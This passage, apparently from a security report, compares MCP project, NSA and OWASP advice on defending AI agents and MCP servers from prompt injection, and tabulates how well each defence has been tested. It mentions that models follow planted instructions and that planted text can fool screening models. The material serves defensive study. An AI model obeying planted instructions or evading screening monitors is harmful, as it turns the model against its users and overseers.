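The MCP project and NSA agree that the protocol can't guarantee safe use by itself. The project recommends setting firm limits with network controls or isolated environments instead of annotations. NSA recommends the same kind of isolation and limiting each server to the files and networks it needs. It also prefers local servers for private data. Local servers reduce exposure to outside operators but don't stop a model from following a planted instruction.

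NSA goes further than the project by asking organisations to log calls, filter outgoing connections and look for unauthorised servers on their networks. It also refers readers to *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which US agencies wrote with their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The law firm Reed Smith says that guidance focuses on systems in which several agents work together.

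According to Nikolaou and colleagues, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice, ranks prompt injection as the most significant risk for these applications. OWASP also warns that planted text can manipulate a model used to screen for such text. The NSA recommends that output filters detect prompt injection, but as one measure among several, so the two positions are compatible.

The evidence behind the advice varies:

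| Advice | Who gives it | Evidence from tests |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce limits outside the model | MCP project, NSA | Progent and CaMeL greatly reduced successful attacks, mostly on fixed benchmarks |
| Ask users before risky actions | MCP project | No measurement of how carefully users review requests |
| Don't rely on a screening model | OWASP | Adaptive attacks defeated most of the defences tested |
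| Filter outgoing connections | NSA | NSA reports no test |
| Log every tool call | NSA | NSA reports no test |

Untested advice can still be sound. For example, a filter that blocks every unapproved website will stop requests to those sites, provided all traffic passes through it. It is unclear whether administrators can keep the list of approved sites accurate without blocking so much work that employees find a way around the filter.
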